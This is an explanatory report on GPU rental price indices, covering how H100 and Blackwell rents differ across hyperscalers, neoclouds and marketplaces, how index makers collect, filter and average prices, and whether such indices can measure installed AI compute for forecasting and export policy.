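# GPU rental price indices as a measure of AI compute capacity, and their use in policy

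## What is rented, who rents it, and what compute capacity means

A GPU rental price index is a published series that tracks the hourly price of renting one AI chip. These chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles public evidence on AI. Silicon Data (2025), a market-data firm, launched what it called the world's first daily index of these prices on 27 May 2025, and other firms have since published their own.

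Anyone with a subscription can look up such a price every day. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for the amount of AI computing hardware in the world, although that amount matters far more to people who forecast AI or try to govern it. Researchers estimate it from company accounts, press reports and satellite pictures, months late and with wide margins of error. This report examines whether a daily price index can be used instead to tell how much AI compute exists, how fast it is growing and how scarce it will be.

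### The chips

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers until the model's output fits a body of data. Inference means running the finished model for a user. Both require enormous numbers of small multiplications, most of which a machine can do in parallel. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, defines AI accelerators as devices that are particularly efficient at such parallel work, which makes them far more effective for AI than ordinary processors. The everyday name, GPU, is short for graphics processing unit, because earlier versions of these chips drew images for video games. People in the trade use the name loosely. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same work and also count as accelerators.

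Nvidia sells more of these chips than anyone else, and four of its models appear repeatedly in the price data. The table's dates come from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains how Epoch AI estimates chip sales. The speeds are ratios of Nvidia's published specifications, with each chip counted in the same way as the H100.

| Chip | First shipped | Peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (H100 = 1) | Place in Nvidia's range |
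|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | 0.3 | Flagship until late 2022 |
| H100 | Late 2022 | 1 | Flagship of 2023 and 2024 |
| H200 | 2024 | About 1 | An H100 with more memory (141 GB against 80 GB) |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 2.3 | First volume chip of the Blackwell generation |

"8-bit" means that the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise, and AI models still work well at the lower precision. When NVIDIA (2022) introduced the H100, it gave the chip's speed as 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 624 trillion for the A100.

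The H100 became the reference chip mostly because of timing. It began shipping by October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the rush for AI hardware. You and colleagues estimate that the H100 and H200, which Nvidia groups as its Hopper generation, brought in about 80% of the company's AI chip revenue in 2023 and 2024. Silicon Data said it started with the H100 because the chip was popular, and other indices did the same. But Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had overtaken Hopper in sales by the middle of 2025, about when the first daily index appeared. An H100 index therefore tracks the rental price of an ageing chip.

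### The GPU-hour, the sellers and the prices

Sellers quote rents per GPU-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. Chips usually come in servers of eight, so a customer who takes one server for a day buys 192 GPU-hours. At $2.35 each, the price that SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives for an H100 on a one-year contract in March 2026, the day costs about $451. (SemiAnalysis is a semiconductor research firm that also helps buyers find chips to rent, so it has some stake in this market.)

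A GPU-hour measures time, and the amount of computing done in that time depends on the chip and how heavily the customer uses it. A B200's peak arithmetic rate is more than twice an H100's. Customers normally pay for the hour whether the chip is fully used or idle.

Three kinds of seller offer GPU-hours. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, for which AI chips are one product among hundreds. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, specialise in renting out AI chips. Marketplaces are platforms on which many owners, some of them small, list chips for rent, and the platform may own none. Epoch AI also counts Meta as a hyperscaler because of the size of its data centres, although Meta has no cloud division and is a customer in this market. This affects later figures.

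These groups also rent chips to each other. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and then rents them to its own customers, and SemiAnalysis heard in early 2026 of renters who split up their clusters and sublet the parts. Adding up every seller's hours would therefore count some chips twice.

Prices come in three kinds as well, which differ by how firmly the two sides commit:

- The on-demand price buys use without any commitment. The customer can stop at any hour.
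- The spot price buys capacity that the seller may take back at short notice, typically because a better-paying customer has turned up.
- The reserved price buys capacity for a fixed term, anything from a month to five years.

The same chip can have quite different prices depending on the type of rental. On-demand prices are the easiest to collect because sellers post them on their websites. SemiAnalysis describes providers who hold these prices fixed for a long time and change them, in a jump, only when the share of their capacity in use is very high or very low. Most rental volume is in reserved contracts of six months or longer, whose prices buyers and sellers negotiate privately and don't publish. AI developers also sign four- and five-year deals for 50 or 100 megawatts of data centre capacity at a time, enough for roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest Blackwell chips. The prices that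 are easy to observe therefore cover only the smaller, more flexible part of the market.

### Stock, flow and price

"Compute capacity" can refer to several different things, and conflating them causes much of the confusion in this area. Suppose a neocloud owns 10,000 H100s. These chips are its stock, or installed compute, which is the processing capacity in place at a given moment, whoever uses it. A month has about 730 hours, so the chips can supply at most 7.3 million GPU-hours per month. If customers rent 60% of those hours, the company sells about 4.4 million GPU-hours that month. This is a flow, a quantity per period. If the rental price is $2 per GPU-hour, the month's revenue is price times flow, or about $8.8 million.

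The neocloud's stock of chips, its sales and its price can each change while another stays the same. If it installs another 1,000 chips, finds no customers for them and chooses to wait rather than cut its price, its stock rises by a tenth while its sales and price do not change. If demand then picks up, it can sell more hours from the same stock at the same price until it runs out of idle chips.

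The new chips that arrive in a given quarter and add to the stock are a separate flow from GPU-hours sold. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that this flow, measured in computing power, has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. "Compute growth" often refers to the growth of this flow and often to the growth of the stock, and the two rates can differ.

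Adding up a stock also requires a common unit, since a million A100s and a million B200s are very different amounts of computing. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, often written H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Some forecasters use a slightly different measure. Dean uses total processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and is about 15,800 for the H100. The two methods mostly agree because a chip usually performs half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long.

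Both measures rely on speeds from a specification sheet, which is a weakness because large models running as agents on long tasks must keep a lot of text in memory, and are often limited more by memory than by arithmetic speed. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, rates chips by how well they serve this kind of work and finds that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit speed grew only 2.6-fold. Most of the gap comes from the Blackwell chips. On Li's measure, one GB300, a later Blackwell model, is equivalent to eight H200s, according to a summary by the Russian trade site ixbt.com, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The same summary notes that the GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in a test on a real model, Kimi K3, so the newer measure has problems too. The H100-equivalent is adequate here, but any estimate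 of total compute depends on the unit chosen, and that choice can change a growth rate by nearly a factor of two.

### Why people want the quantity, and why they cannot see it

Forecasters want to know how much compute is installed because their models multiply by it. Dean's forecast of April 2025, for example, multiplies the world's stock of AI compute, which he expected to grow 2.25 times a year to the end of 2027, by the leading AI company's share, which he expected to grow 1.5 times a year. That company's compute therefore grows about 3.4 times a year in the forecast. Dean calculates the size of its training runs and the number of AI systems it can run at once from its compute, so an error in the estimate of the world's stock carries through to both.

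The world's total compute also limits how long the largest AI developers can keep growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a case where the two largest developers together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that they can grow no faster than the industry as a whole. When such a slowdown might come depends on the size and growth of the world total, which nobody measures directly.

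Governments have their own reasons to measure compute capacity, most visibly in export policy. The United States cut off sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China in October 2023 and of the weaker H20 in April 2025. Nvidia had designed all three to comply with earlier American rules. To judge whether such controls work, governments mainly need to know how much compute China has installed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Such estimates are hard to check, and Epoch AI's figures for compute owned by Chinese companies exclude smuggled chips.

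Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so estimators work backwards from revenue and an assumed price per chip. Nvidia discloses the most, but its figures are still hard to reconcile. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Hopper chips had brought in $100 billion outside China, while You et al. put the figure at about $126 billion from their reading of Nvidia's accounts. Rounding may explain part of the difference. AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary server processors. Google does not disclose TPU volumes, so researchers infer them from the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies the chips to Google. For most of its estimates, Epoch AI gives a 90% range whose upper end is about twice its lower end.

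A chip may sit unused for weeks or months after it leaves the factory, until it has a server, a building and a power supply. Epoch AI calculates that assuming a three-month lag between delivery and use lowers the estimate of compute in operation at the end of 2025 by a fifth, and assuming a six-month lag lowers it by two-fifths.

Chip owners are no more open than chipmakers. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it rents, but analysts must guess which chip models it uses to estimate the number of chips from that figure. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a database that draws on satellite images and permits, fills part of the gap. It covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

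A larger difficulty with using rental prices is that much of this hardware never reaches the rental market. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. They rent some of it out, train their own models on some, and use the rest for products such as search and for choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI considers it quite unclear how these three uses rank by size. Meta uses its chips itself. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half includes the compute that runs Google's own Gemini models when it sells them to companies.

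Hardware can also move from its owner's use to the rental market. xAI, a developer that is now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis for its own models. By May 2026 it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. This single private contract brought a very large block of compute into the rental market without adding any chips to the world's stock.

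## Why the same chip rents at different prices

In June 2026 a customer could rent an H100 for about $0.95 an hour from one seller and about $7.40 from another. A price index combines such offers into one number, whose meaning depends on why the offers differ. Some sellers charge more because they provide a better service. Part of the gap exists only in list prices, because large customers negotiate lower rates. Some sellers may also be able to charge more because their customers would find it costly to switch.

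### The size of the gap

The lowest prices are on marketplaces such as Vast.ai, where the chips' owners set their own rates. *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026), a page from an anonymous tracker, lists the typical H100 there in June at about $1.93 an hour on demand and $0.95 if the owner could interrupt the rental, with some interruptible offers near $0.75.

Silicon Data's index for neoclouds and marketplaces stood at about $2.60 in the same month, and its hyperscaler index at about $7.40, according to *Silicon Data GPU Rental Index*, a third-party guide to the firm's data. The neocloud and marketplace index moved a lot during the year, from just under $2 in January to close to $3 by early August, according to the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026).

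Some hyperscalers post much higher prices than $7.40. Keenable's *Cheap H100 compute can become expensive once data leaves the cloud* (2026), an automated scan of price pages on 23 August, found $6.88 at Amazon's AWS, $10.00 at Oracle, $11.06 at Google and $12.29 at Microsoft. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, written for the technology research firm AIMultiple, compared 52 providers in May 2026 and found that hyperscalers list a given chip at three to six times the lowest neocloud prices. That ratio is larger than the 2.8 between Silicon Data's two indices because Sarı compares hyperscalers with the cheapest neocloud offers, while Silicon Data uses a typical one.

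*Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown. Its publisher, Compute Credit Index Research (CCIR), compiles daily rates from sellers' posted prices. It sorts offers into three tiers by what comes with the chip and takes the median of each. The table gives CCIR's H100 rates on three dates in spring 2026, with the tier definitions of 5 May.

| CCIR tier | What the customer gets | 26 April | 3 May | 5 May |
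|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Servers reserved for one customer, a very fast network, managed operations, support, regulatory compliance | $6.52 | $6.52 | $6.88 |
| 2 | Servers reserved for one customer, a fast network | $3.59 | $3.74 | $3.29 |
| 3 | Shared or marketplace machines, a slow or undisclosed network, no support | $2.69 | $2.40 | $2.57 |

On 5 May the top tier cost 2.7 times as much as the bottom tier. CCIR calls the tiers "three products that happen to share a chip". CCIR publishes tiered rates, so it has a professional interest in this view, but customers can check most of the differences it describes.

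### What a better hour includes

The network between chips matters most to customers who train large models, and not at all to those who run a small model on a single chip. Training spreads the work over many chips, which exchange results after every step and wait for the slowest before they start the next, so a slow network leaves chips idle. CCIR's top tier requires a network that moves at least 3 terabits a second for each server, with direct access to other servers' memory. Its middle tier requires only 400 gigabits, less than a seventh of that.

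Nvidia also sells the H100 in different versions under one name. The PCIe version is a card that fits a standard slot. The SXM version sits on a shared board, where fast links called NVLink connect the chips in a server. Sacra's *Lambda's H100 Price Advantage* gives Lambda's prices as $2.49 for PCIe and $3.29 for SXM, so SXM costs 32% more at the same seller. Some buyers won't accept PCIe. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*, a September 2026 market report from the price-reporting firm Shanghai Metals Market, describes one such buyer, a company in southern China that wanted up to ten H200 servers. Price trackers often merge different versions of a chip under one label. Sarı does this with the 40 GB and 80 GB A100s, and did the same with three kinds of Google H100 server.

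A larger cluster can cost more or less per chip. Many chips in one place, on one network, are worth more to a developer than the same number scattered across sellers, and they are harder to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s (eight servers) in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out completely. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. But a customer who wants thousands of chips for years can negotiate a lower rate. Small customers can also pay for chips they don't use. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices*, which uses sellers' price lists checked in October 2026, derives AWS's $6.88 per chip-hour from the $55.04 hourly price of an eight-chip server. A customer who rents that server but needs only one chip pays $55.04 for each hour of H100 time it uses.

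The value of an uninterrupted hour is easier to isolate, because the same seller often offers the same chip both on demand and as a "spot" rental, which can be interrupted. Sarı pairs each seller's on-demand and spot prices for the same chip and month. In November 2026 the median spot discount was 46% for the group of chips that includes the H100. Spot customers must save their progress regularly and restart after each interruption. If a job loses 40 minutes every five hours to this, the customer gets four hours and twenty minutes of work for the price of five hours, so an hourly price of $1.00 comes to $1.15 per hour of work. That loss would justify a discount of only 13%. The rest of the 46% presumably reflects the risk that no machine is free when the customer wants to restart, and the many jobs that can't stop at all, such as serving a chatbot's users.

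The discount for interruptible rentals changes with supply and demand, so a fixed correction cannot account for it. On one November day Spheron, a rental platform, charged 17% less for an interruptible H100 than for an uninterrupted one, and 53% less for an interruptible B200. In the spring SemiAnalysis saw customers compete to pay $14 an hour for interruptible B200s at AWS, close to the ordinary AWS price of $14.24 that Sarı recorded in May.

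Sarı attributes hyperscalers' higher prices to the services they bundle with the chip: compliance with American health-data and government security standards, contractual guarantees of service, identity management, links to the customer's other systems and round-the-clock support. Some customers need these services. A hospital, for example, can't put patient records on an unknown provider's server, however low the price. A single company may also charge more for greater control over the machine. Keenable's *Discounted H100s cluster near $1.50–$2.25 per GPU-hour* found H100s at RunPod for $1.99 per GPU-hour in the company's community marketplace and about $2.69 in a more controlled tier, although a different version of the chip may account for part of the difference.

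The hourly price leaves out the fees that several hyperscalers charge for moving data out of their cloud. Keenable calculates that a customer who sends out 10 GB for every GPU-hour pays about $0.90 extra per hour at AWS and $1.20 at Google, while Lambda charges nothing. A customer who trains a model and keeps all the files inside the cloud avoids the fee.

Rents vary by location because services that must answer users quickly need chips near them, some customers must keep data in a particular country, and costs and export rules differ from place to place. SMM publishes separate rents for different regions of China. In September 2026 its highest H100 rent in the Yangtze River Delta, the area around Shanghai, was 87,000 yuan a month for a server, or 15.1 yuan (a little over $2) per chip-hour. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* also describes a customer who offered 100,000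 yuan a month for a three-month rental and found no servers. Deals that fail for lack of chips produce no transaction price, so during a shortage the recorded prices can understate what customers would pay for a machine they could use immediately.

Longer contracts usually cost less per hour because they reduce the seller's risk of idle chips. Sarı puts the usual neocloud discount at 15–30% for a commitment of four to twelve weeks, and Keenable found Lambda H100s at $1.89 an hour under a three-year reservation, far below Lambda's on-demand price. The discount can disappear when buyers fear a shortage and will pay to secure supply. Silicon Data (2026) reported in April that long contracts were not meaningfully cheaper than on-demand rental and that some cost more. SemiAnalysis heard of H100 customers renewing at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier. Prepayment also raises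 the effective price above the hourly rate, as when a customer pays a fifth of a five-year contract in advance.

### How much work an hour delivers

Rented hours can also differ in how much work the chip gets done, even when the chip and the seller's promises are the same.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, distinguish a chip's nominal capacity, the speed on its specification sheet, from the computing that reaches the customer's job. They describe three reasons a customer may get less than the nominal capacity. Chips that work together lose time communicating. Conditions in the data centre can also slow chips down, such as overheating, faults or sharing a server with other users' work. Finally, a seller may overstate the hardware or lie about its location, especially on platforms with many small owners.

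Li and colleagues measured part of the first loss by timing the operation in which all the chips in a server with eight H100s combine their results. They found a scaling efficiency of 87% for small messages and 93% for large ones. The loss can be much larger across servers, and the fixed correction factors that the team's formula replaces range from 0.95 down to 0.50. The team also rated several chips by its own calibration and from the specification sheets. The two ratings differed by about 10% for the H200, 31% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74% for AMD's MI300X. These figures deserve some caution because the researchers work for a Shanghai company that is promoting its own unit of compute, and outsiders cannot reproduce the calibrated ratings from published specifications.

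The correction factors make it possible to compare CCIR's tiers by the work they deliver:

cost of a delivered hour = hourly price ÷ share of nominal performance that reaches the job

On 5 May, tier 3 machines rented for $2.57 and tier 2 machines for $3.29. If a poor network limits a tier 3 machine to 50% of its nominal performance on a large training job, its effective price is $5.14. If a tier 2 machine delivers 95%, its effective price is $3.46. The tier 3 machine is 22% cheaper to rent but costs about 50% more for the same work. The two would cost the same for that work if tier 3 delivered 78% of tier 2's performance. These percentages are illustrative, since CCIR does not measure performance, but they show why it makes sense for many customers to pay more for a good network. The network makes no difference to a job that fits on one chip, so tier 3 is 22% cheaper for that job. An index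 maker who adjusts for network quality therefore has to decide whether the adjustment is for customers running large training jobs or those running single-chip jobs.

The same arithmetic explains much less of the price difference between tier 2 and tier 1. Tier 1 cost 2.1 times as much, so performance alone would explain its price only if it did more than twice the work per hour. For that to happen, a dedicated tier 2 server with a decent network would have to lose over half its performance. A few very large jobs may come close to losing that much. For all other jobs, the extra $3.59 an hour must pay for services and guarantees, or for something other than quality.

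Even chips of the same model in servers of the same design vary in performance. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes a study in which Sinha and colleagues tested five large GPU clusters with different sizes, cooling systems and chip makers. Performance varied more for the jobs that did the most arithmetic, because each chip adjusts its clock speed to stay within its power limit. A slow chip tends to stay slow, so an operator or a patient customer can find it by testing, but not from the model name and price alone.

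Customers cause the widest differences. McDougall, Scott and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Agora*, ran eight language models on one server with eight B200s, varying the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. They recorded how heavily each run used the chips' arithmetic units, their memory connections and the links between chips. Use of a single resource differed by up to 45 times between runs. Writing an answer can saturate the memory connections and leave the arithmetic units nearly idle, while reading a long document does the opposite.

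Such differences limit how much any correction based on product features can achieve. To go further, Silicon Data has since December 2025 adjusted its indices for interconnect, cluster size, location and differences between individual machines (Silicon Data, 2025). It also sells SiliconMark, a benchmark that tests clusters directly. According to The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* (2026), it built the benchmark because two clusters of identical chips do not produce identical output. Testing can measure a machine's capability but not how much of it a customer will use.

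### List prices and captive customers

Most indices start from posted prices because private contracts are hard to see. Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?* (2026) compares posted and contract prices for the B200 and the B300, a later Blackwell chip. In April 2026, B200s in its set of privately negotiated neocloud deals rented for an average of $3.82 an hour, 27% below the listed $5.24. B300s rented for an average of $4.03, 22% below the listed $5.20. Compute Desk sells this transaction data, so it has a reason to emphasise how misleading list prices are, but SemiAnalysis reaches a similar conclusion from its own deals. It adds that posted prices often change only after contract prices have moved.

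Transaction prices are also an imperfect measure. Compute Desk found that the B300 and the B200 swapped places as the more expensive chip four times in two months. Some of this must come from which deals happened to close, because deals differ in length, location and seller. Compute Desk thinks the bigger reason is that buyers and sellers have no public price to compare against. If so, two customers can pay quite different amounts for equivalent hours just because one knew less about prices.

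Hyperscalers keep their discounts private, so the gap in posted prices may differ from the gap in what customers pay. The third-party guide to Silicon Data's indices describes hyperscalers' posted rates as ceilings that seldom move. Large customers certainly pay less, but equal percentage discounts would leave the price ratio at 2.8. If hyperscalers and neoclouds both took 27% off, for example, the hyperscaler price would fall from $7.40 to about $5.40 and the neocloud price from $2.60 to about $1.90. To close the gap entirely, hyperscalers would have to cut their prices by 65% while neoclouds charged the full list price. Smaller differences in discounting would close part of it.

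Some posted prices are for chips that customers cannot rent. Keenable gives CoreWeave's H100 rate as $6.16 and notes that CoreWeave had committed all its capacity and offered none on demand. CCIR's *Availability Observatory* (2026), which monitors 19 GPU clouds, counted 292 combinations of chip configuration and region on 3 May, of which customers could rent only 48 at the time.

The other explanation for high hyperscaler prices is that their customers have little choice. In its March 2025 rating of GPU clouds, SemiAnalysis wrote that hyperscalers charge more because large businesses rent mostly from them and CoreWeave, and seldom from smaller neoclouds. Those businesses may value the bundle enough to pay for it, or they may already keep their data, staff accounts and software with one cloud company and stay because moving would be slow and expensive. Fees for taking data out add to the expense.

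Sacra's *NeoClouds Win on Reserved GPU Pricing* gives an example that slightly supports the second explanation. When a company named Iambic compared providers, Lambda and CoreWeave met its hardware requirements, while AWS and Oracle were either more expensive or did not yet have the network it needed. Once the hardware was good enough, Iambic chose mainly on price. It was free to move and saw little worth paying extra for, at least for this job. But Sacra also reports that hyperscalers still win more customers where storage, access control and continuously running services matter, which supports the first explanation. The evidence doesn't show how large each effect is.

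The uncertain part of the gap seems to lie between CCIR's tier 2 and tier 1. The price rises by $2.34 from an interruptible Vast.ai rental at $0.95 to tier 2 at $3.29, and the customer gets something identifiable at each step: protection from interruption, a dedicated server, a better network. Tier 1 is another $3.59 higher. That difference reflects real services, but also list prices that big customers don't pay and whatever sellers can charge customers who are unlikely to leave.

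### What the gaps do to estimates of capacity

The simplest error is to use a price that is too high or too low. An analyst estimating how many GPU-hours a sum of money bought would get 2.8 times as many at $2.60 an hour as at $7.40. Neither price is right for an AI developer with a five-year contract, because neither index includes what that developer pays.

An index's trend can also mislead when prices for the same chip change at different rates. Silicon Data's neocloud price for the H100 rose by roughly half between January and August 2026, while AWS's on-demand price was $6.88 in both August and October. An index weighted towards hyperscaler price lists would have made the market look calm in a year when customers struggled to find chips at all. AWS's own prices also diverged. Keenable's automated scan in August found a price of $3.93 per H100 for AWS's Capacity Blocks, which customers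 pay for in advance and use within a set period. IntuitionLabs found $5.97 in October. If the scan was right, AWS raised the Capacity Blocks price by about half in seven weeks without changing its more visible on-demand price.

Two indices of the same chip can disagree for similar reasons. In May 2026 Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the H100 price had risen 63% within a month, using data from Ornn, a competitor of Silicon Data. Silicon Data's own index rose only modestly over that period. Ornn's price then fell from about $3.20 to $2.63, and by late May the two indices were within a cent of each other. According to the third-party guide, the episode suggests that Silicon Data's wider sample is more reliable, which may be right. But Ornn's narrower sample may have picked up a real shortage among one group of sellers that was averaged out in the wider sample.

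CCIR's rates can also change because offers move between groups. Between 26 April and 5 May, its tier 1 price for the H100 rose by about 6%, while tier 2 fell by 8% and tier 3 by 4%. Over the same period, CCIR moved Lambda's on-demand service and the neocloud Hyperstack from its list of typical tier 2 sellers to tier 3, and the number of sellers behind the tier 2 median dropped from seven to four. The tier 2 price may therefore have fallen without any seller cutting its price. Prices based on so few sellers can also change sharply. The tier 3 price for the B200 rose from $3.77, based on four sellers, to $5.98, based on five, in those nine days.

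A single listing can also shift the median price in a larger sample. Sarı found that when Google added a more expensive H100 server to its price list, the median H100 price rose from about $2 to about $3, although neocloud prices were falling. This is a composition effect, a change in the average caused by a change in which offers are sampled, and index makers have methods to remove it.

Marketplaces pose the largest problem for tracking capacity, because their prices change most often but they cover few of the chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) cites Nvidia's disclosures that four or five customers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026. The owners who rent out chips on marketplaces share the other half with neoclouds, governments and ordinary companies, and many chips never reach the rental market. Sarı could confirm that 30% of H100 listings were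 available in November 2026, but warns that such percentages describe catalogue entries, which can come and go without a comparable change in installed chips. If the owner of 500 H100s takes them off Vast.ai to rent them to a single customer for a year, the supply there shrinks and the price may rise, even though the same 500 chips are still running.

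## How a rental price index is calculated and corrected

The maker of a rental price index collects prices, discards suspect ones, makes unlike offers comparable, averages them and decides what to publish when some are missing. These choices affect how far the index moves when an owner withdraws a listing. Makers choose differently at each step, and the results can be far apart. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one of SemiAnalysis's two H100 indices fell by 1% while the other rose by 38%.

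### Collecting the prices

Most index makers work from listings, which a program can read from sellers' websites. CF Benchmarks, a London firm that publishes reference prices for financial contracts, describes one such calculation in full in its *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026). According to the disclaimer, the method is a draft that the firm's oversight body has not approved, so the rules may change, but they include exact thresholds where other firms give only descriptions. CF Benchmarks collects on-demand prices for the SXM version of the H100 chip from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces, leaving out the hyperscalers. Thirteen of the 15 sellers' prices come through a single platform, Shadeform, which gathers offers from many clouds.

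Silicon Data started its H100 index with 3.5 million price points from various rental platforms. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, the unofficial guide to the firm's figures, describes tens of thousands of listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces. Sarı and CCIR also start from posted prices, as does GPU Markets (2026), a small site that publishes a daily median of advertised rates.

Listings show only asking prices, so SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 market participants every month, including neoclouds and their customers, to learn what customers pay on longer contracts. It publishes the range that contains the middle half of the prices for a one-year H100 contract. The range for March 2026 was $2.00 to $2.70, and the headline figure of $2.35 is its midpoint. SemiAnalysis checks the answers against transaction records and deals that it arranges itself. It considers one-year contracts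 the most sensitive to a shortage, because large buyers turn to them when the capacity they have booked for four or five years runs short. Outsiders can't check the individual answers, and sellers who take part may have a reason to quote high.

SemiAnalysis' other H100 index is a composite. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, a program collects prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers, and the firm combines them with survey answers. The firm prefers sources whose prices move with the market to those with static price lists.

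Ornn, a competitor of Silicon Data, calculates its index from completed deals. *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (Chowdhry, 2026) reports the claim that this is the first compute index built only from transactions, and describes the prices as spot prices. a16z crypto, which led Ornn's $33 million seed round, describes trades across regions and contract lengths in *Investing in Ornn*. GPU Markets describes prices that data centres and buyers negotiate. These accounts leave it unclear how much long contracts count towards the index, which matters because prices for long contracts and immediate rentals can move very differently.

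| Index | Prices collected | Kind of rental |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year | Monthly survey of more than 100 participants | One-year contracts |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | Prices from all types of seller, plus survey answers for the H100 | Short-term and contract rentals together |
| CF Benchmarks (draft) | Listings from 15 neoclouds and marketplaces | On-demand |
| Silicon Data | Listings from clouds, brokers and marketplaces | Current market rates, with neoclouds and hyperscalers apart |
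| Ornn | Completed transactions | Spot, or several contract lengths, depending on the account |
| Compute Desk | Privately negotiated neocloud deals | Contracts of different lengths |

The word "spot" adds to the confusion because cloud companies use it for interruptible capacity, while commodity traders use it for goods sold for immediate delivery. The unofficial guide uses the traders' meaning when it calls Silicon Data's figure a spot price and compares it to the spot price of oil. An analyst who took the figure for the price of interruptible capacity would think that interruptible H100s cost $2.60 an hour in June 2026, when they cost about $0.95 on Vast.ai.

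### Discarding suspect prices

Automated collection picks up mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point or a machine the owner has listed twice. CF Benchmarks deletes duplicates, prices it cannot convert to dollars per GPU-hour, and marketplace listings for machines the marketplace has not verified. It then averages each seller's remaining prices and excludes a seller if its average has changed by more than 33% since the last accepted figure or is more than 60% from the median seller's. An excluded seller returns once its average is within 30% of the median.

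The second test would remove most hyperscalers even if the rules allowed them. If the median were $2.60, acceptable averages would range from $1.04 to $4.16. That would exclude AWS at its listed H100 price of $6.88, and a seller of interruptible machines at $0.95.

The first test has a more awkward side effect, because on-demand prices tend to change rarely and in jumps. Suppose a neocloud raises its H100 price from $2.50 to $3.50 because it has sold out. The price has risen 40%, so CF Benchmarks drops the seller. If the median of the other sellers is $2.60, the new price is 35% above it, and the seller stays out until the median reaches $2.69. The filter can't distinguish a real price rise from a typing error, so the index reacts late to the sellers who have raised their prices most.

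SemiAnalysis also rejects a price that jumps implausibly far in one step, but it does not publish the limit. Pulse, another index publisher, instead flags any price more than 50% away from the median, keeps it unless someone finds a data fault, and records every exclusion on a public page. This method lets in more noise and takes staff time, but it keeps genuine price rises in the index. Strict filters also make it harder to move an index by posting a false price.

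### The composition effect

An index maker can easily remove some differences between offers by dividing the price of an eight-chip server by eight and converting a monthly rate into an hourly one. The differences in service, network and commitment that separate a $2.50 hour from a $7.00 hour remain, and they distort the index when the mix of offers in the sample changes.

Take a sample of 100 H100 offers, 50 from hyperscalers at $7.00 and 50 from marketplaces at $2.50:

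average = (50 × $7.00 + 50 × $2.50) ÷ 100 = $4.75

A month later every seller charges what it charged before, but the sample now contains 30 hyperscaler offers and 70 marketplace offers:

average = (30 × $7.00 + 70 × $2.50) ÷ 100 = $3.85

The average falls by 19% although no price has changed. The median falls even more, by 47%, from $4.75 in the first month (halfway between the two groups' prices) to $2.50 in the second.

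The simplest correction is a matched-model index, which uses only the offers that appear in both months. For each one the index maker divides the new price by the old price, and then takes the geometric mean of these ratios:

change in index = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n), where r = new price ÷ old price

In the example, 80 offers match, 30 from hyperscalers and 50 from marketplaces. Every matched offer has a price ratio of 1 ($7.00 ÷ $7.00 for hyperscalers and $2.50 ÷ $2.50 for marketplaces), so the index does not change. The 20 hyperscaler offers that disappeared and the 20 marketplace offers that arrived are unmatched and have no effect.

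A matched-model index leaves out offers that are not listed in both periods, which can hide a real change. If a shortage removes the offers at $2.50 and leaves only those at $7.00, a customer who needs a chip that day has to pay 2.8 times as much. The index shows no change, because the prices of the remaining offers are the same as before. The method also needs the same offers to stay listed, which is difficult in a marketplace where machines come and go every day.

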